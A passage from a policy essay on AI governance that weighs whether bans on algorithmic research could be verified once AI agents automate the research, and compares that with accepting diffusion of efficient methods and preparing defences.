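All these measures assume that people do the research. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the work themselves. Companies are moving in that direction. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and writing code is different from deciding which experiments are worth running, so it doesn't measure how much of the efficiency growth comes from AI.

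A research ban would be harder to verify if AI systems did the research. Inspectors can interview scientists, but an AI agent improving a training method may look much like one fixing ordinary software. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to confirm that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing prohibited research. They therefore want a halt before AI systems can do such research.

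Automation could also make algorithmic research depend more on compute, because AI agents, unlike human researchers, need chips even when they aren't running experiments. By the earlier estimate, ten thousand agents would take about 33 racks, not counting the compute for their experiments. A government that controlled large clusters would then have some control over large-scale research, although a small group could still run a few agents privately.

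How much those few agents could achieve depends on which ideas remain to be found. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be especially good at finding compute-independent advances, because small experiments can test them. If the largest remaining gains appear only in big models, as Josephson believes, the owners of big clusters will find most of them.

### Preparing for ideas to spread

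Governments could instead accept that efficient methods will spread, and use the time before they do to carry out the defensive work described earlier and plan how to cope with attacks that still succeed. This approach does not require controlling research, and the preparations would be useful even if progress turned out slower than expected.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that no affordable defence will work. Even where defence wins in the long run, as it may in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders have secured everything. They also expect superintelligence to produce entirely new weapons, at least one of which would be impossible to defend against in practice.

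The point about timing is convincing, but it supports delay more than prohibition. If leading companies kept an important method secret for six months, defenders would have six more months to use the better models first. The case for a worldwide research ban depends on the claim about superintelligence, for which Scher and colleagues offer an argument but little direct evidence. Someone who accepts that claim could reasonably consider decades of supervised research justified. For more familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks by criminals, temporary secrecy around a few methods and faster defensive work are much easier to justify than a system of interviewing scientists about their ideas.
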